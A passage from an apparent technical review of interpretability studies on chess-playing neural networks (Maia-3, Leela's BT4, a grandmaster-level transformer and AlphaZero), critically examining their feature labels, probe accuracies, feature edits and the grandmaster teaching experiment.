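where + marks the good line and − the bad one, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up their sizes. The left part grows when a c-feature has different strengths in the two lines, and the right part grows when the same d-feature fires in both.

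As a sanity check, Poupart trained linear probes to predict from the features which kind of line a position came from. The F1 was 0.537 with the c-features, 0.566 with the d-features and 0.578 with both. The paper's text says that the c-features did better, but its table shows the opposite. If each kind of line supplies half of the cases, always predicting "good" would give a higher F1, 0.67. Under the same assumption, the reported precision and recall correspond to accuracies of about 54, 57 and 58 per cent. The features therefore carry little information about which line is better, and the two groups differ much less than intended. The scores may be low partly because the probes classified one square at a time.

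Other checks exposed faulty features. One fires mainly on the square a1, and another fires on almost every square in one line of play but does not fire in a position from another line. Of the c-features, 153 fired less than 0.1 per cent of the time, while 119 d-features fired more than 10 per cent of the time. Poupart also names a feature for the safety of pieces and one for threats by a rook, but calls these examples "cherry-picked". The study did not compare any feature with a coded concept. A rook's threats are easy to code, so at least that name could be tested.

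### Rules and edits in a Leela transformer

Lin and colleagues, who wrote the rules for the pawn-capture and skewer features described earlier, decomposed all 15 layers of BT4, a Leela transformer. Without search, BT4 won all five games against a player rated above 2,100. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and a second part that processes each square separately. The researchers used transcoders for the second part and a similar method, low-rank sparse attention, for the first. Each feature in low-rank sparse attention carries a single number from some squares to another, so it shows where the information came from as well as where it arrived.

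Each layer has equal numbers of attention and transcoder features, with 30 of each active per square. Their reconstructions explain more than 60 per cent of the variance in every part of the network, though nearly 40 per cent could remain unexplained in the worst-reconstructed parts.

To label each feature, the researchers first looked at the squares where it fired most strongly. Three chess players then rated the consistency of the firings from 1 to 5 in a blind comparison. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and the network's own neurons 2.05. The table shows more of the researchers' rules, with F1 scores calculated from the published precision and recall.

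| Rule for the square where the feature fires | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds an opposing knight | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| One of the player's bishops can reach it | 98.7% | 85.8% | 0.92 |
| The player's queen or rook could give check from it | 64.5% | 75.2% | 0.69 |
| An opposing rook defends it along a rank | 99.3% | 23.8% | 0.38 |
| The opposing queen threatens mate in one on it | 67.0% | 10.0% | 0.17 |

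The best-matched concept is a fact that BT4 receives as input. The list has no rule for pins or forks. The recall figures may also be too high, because Lin and colleagues computed them from at most 1,000 activations per feature. If that sample contains only positions where the feature fires somewhere, it leaves out every position where the concept is present but the feature does not fire at all.

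The researchers also edited features to see how the move probabilities changed. In their main example, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing the pawn on h7. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and ranks a pawn capture higher, at 35.8 per cent. One feature marks squares that an opposing rook defends. When the researchers copied it onto h7, as if Black's rook protected the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 per cent.

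In another edit, they switched off the feature for White's own pawn on g2. The probability of checkmate rose to 90.6 per cent, close to the 91.7 per cent they got by removing the pawn from the board. Few edits can be checked against such a clear standard. The agreement is not very surprising, because this feature is in the first layer and only encodes where the pawns are.

The explanation of why the pawn matters is weaker. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes the network overestimate its need to defend, partly through a later feature for queen exchanges. But changing that feature directly raised the probability of checkmate by no more than 3.6 percentage points, out of a difference of about 62, so most of the effect must come about in some other way.

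### Human concepts in deeper layers

In the tests of Maia-3 and BT4, researchers start from features and try to name them. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues instead started from six strategic concepts and looked for where a strong network represents them. Their network is an 18-layer transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search.

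The labels came from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of positions that experts sorted by theme, with about 100 per theme. For a harder test, the researchers collected 240 positions from Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so memorised openings don't help. Players rated above 2,200 labelled these positions. One probe was a sparse concept vector, a direction along which positions with the concept should score higher than positions without it. Another probe used logistic regression, the standard linear method for yes-or-no labels.

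| Concept | Vector, standard chess | Vector, Chess960 | Regression, standard chess | Regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
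| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |

Guessing would presumably be right half the time. The probes in the Chess960 columns were trained only on standard chess. Lomasov and colleagues report a 10 to 20 per cent drop in accuracy and attribute it to memorised patterns, but across all their probes accuracy falls by only 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. Each concept has only 40 positive Chess960 positions, so several of these drops could be due to chance, although accuracy falls for every probe.

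The vector's advantage over regression may also come from the scoring. Its training compares a positive position with a negative one, and ranking a pair is easier than classifying a single position. If the scores are normally distributed, a direction that correctly ranks 85 per cent of pairs will correctly classify only about 77 per cent of single positions.

The main finding is that the concept vectors were less accurate in deeper layers. They were usually right 80 to 85 per cent of the time in layers 2 and 5, but typically only 50 to 65 per cent of the time by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations, which help the network win games but do not match human thinking.

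A simpler explanation is that the network may discard a concept after using it to judge a move. The network's input is a position followed by a candidate move, and both linear probes read only the activations at the token for that move, which the network uses for its estimate. The network might use a knight outpost to judge the move in layer 8 and keep only the judgement in layer 15. Information about the outpost would then have disappeared from that token without any alien concept replacing it.

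Lin and colleagues found a related pattern in BT4. They measured how much each square's features affected the probability of the chosen move in 1,000 positions. In deeper layers, this influence was increasingly concentrated on the move's starting and destination squares, and nearly all of it was there by the end of the network. This fits BT4's design, which computes each move's score from those two squares.

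The early accuracies also need a baseline, because the probes read at the token that contains the move. A move from g2 to g4, for example, strongly suggests that the theme is the advance of the f-, g- and h-pawns. A probe given only the text of the move would show how much of the 80 to 85 per cent accuracy comes from such hints. If much of it does, the decline may mostly show that the network discards the text of the move once it has evaluated the move.

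The researchers also trained a third probe on all the tokens, and its accuracy fell with depth too. This is some evidence that the concepts also fade from the rest of the network. But the decline is hard to interpret, because the third probe was right only 57 to 67 per cent of the time on standard chess, perhaps for lack of training positions. The concepts might also remain in a non-linear form, as Pálsson and McGrath and colleagues suggested for other chess networks.

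An accuracy near 50 per cent shows that a probe cannot read a human label, but it doesn't show that the network has learned an unfamiliar concept. To separate the two explanations, researchers could code outposts, probe the squares where they occur, and compare positions where the chosen move uses the outpost with positions where it doesn't. If late layers keep the information used to choose the move, the outpost should stay readable through more layers when the move uses it.

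### Teaching a concept that has no label

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, set out to find concepts in AlphaZero that people might not have. *PNAS* published a version of the study in 2025. The method starts from AlphaZero's search, which chooses one line of play in each position and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept explains the choice, and look for a direction v in the activations that separates the lines. They take the v with the smallest |v₁| + |v₂| + … that satisfies

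v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t, at every step t

where z⁺_t is the activation vector after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻_t the one for a rejected line. For concepts that the chosen line avoids, they reverse the inequality. (As printed, a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition, so the actual computation must demand some minimum gap.)

To avoid simple ideas, the researchers used only positions where the final AlphaZero network and a checkpoint 75 Elo points weaker preferred different moves. This gave 3,974 positions from 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself.

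They first checked that the method could recover known concepts. In the last layer before the network splits into its move and value parts, the inequalities held in new cases 99 per cent of the time for the presence of a piece, 92 per cent for themes from the Strategic Test Suite and 76 per cent for Stockfish's concepts. Strategic themes can therefore still be readable late in a strong network. The 92 per cent is not directly comparable with the accuracies from Lomasov and colleagues because it comes from comparing chosen lines with rejected ones, and a direction that only separated good positions from bad ones could also do well on that test.

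An unlabelled concept can't be checked against existing labels, so Schut and colleagues tested whether it could be taught. They collected prototypes, which are positions where the concept is especially clear. For the student, they chose the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that picked the final network's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes to match the final network's move probabilities. They then counted how often it picked the final network's move in the remaining prototypes, and compared it with a student trained on random positions.

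This works as a check because the prototypes for a meaningless direction would be unrelated positions, so studying some of them would help with the others no more than studying random positions would. If studying the prototypes helps more, they probably share something that can be learned, even if nobody can name it or write it as code.

The gain was only partly specific to the concept. Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions, so the prototypes may partly be better training examples in general. The test also doesn't show that the prototypes share only one idea. Even so, the filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

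A second filter looked for novelty. The researchers found the main directions in AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games, and did the same for 17,184 positions from human games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions of either kind:

novelty = error with k human directions − error with k AlphaZero directions

A concept passed only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried. This filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 1.7 per cent of the original candidates passed both filters.

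A concept that is novel in this sense may not be new to human players. The concept vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games have a natural advantage in rebuilding them. A useful control would be to extract vectors from human games in the same way and see how many also count as new. A concept can also be familiar to strong players but rare in their games.

### Four grandmasters

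The final test used people as students. Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move and the player's comments did not give a wrong reason for it. The paper reports percentages without names, and these correspond to the following counts:

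| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 puzzles |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 puzzles |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 puzzles |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 1 puzzle |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 | 11 puzzles |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved its bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move to h6, then retreated the bishop to e3. The grandmaster had played the bishop to e3 at once. With the pawn on h6, White could later sacrifice the queen for long-term pressure against the weakened king. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. For another concept, about valuing space over material, a player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

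Schut and colleagues also tried to describe the new concepts in terms of known ones by measuring which tend to occur together. For example, they linked the concept behind the bishop move to Stockfish's score for space. But their method linked 29 per cent of possible pairs, so a single link is weak evidence of what a concept means.

If the puzzles were independent and equally hard, a difference as large as the overall rise from 25 to 46 per cent would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time on a cautious test. But the puzzles before and after the lesson were different, and the later ones may have been easier. The results for individual players are too small to interpret, especially the gain of a single puzzle.

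More seriously, the human test had no equivalent of the student trained on random positions. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster may just have learned to expect quiet, unusual moves, regardless of the concept being taught. Kramnik had also worked on the earlier AlphaZero study, so he already knew the program's style well.

A control group could study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. If this group solved 36 per cent of the final puzzles and players who had studied the right concepts solved 46 per cent, each group would need to attempt about 375 puzzles, or 12 each for 31 grandmasters, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.
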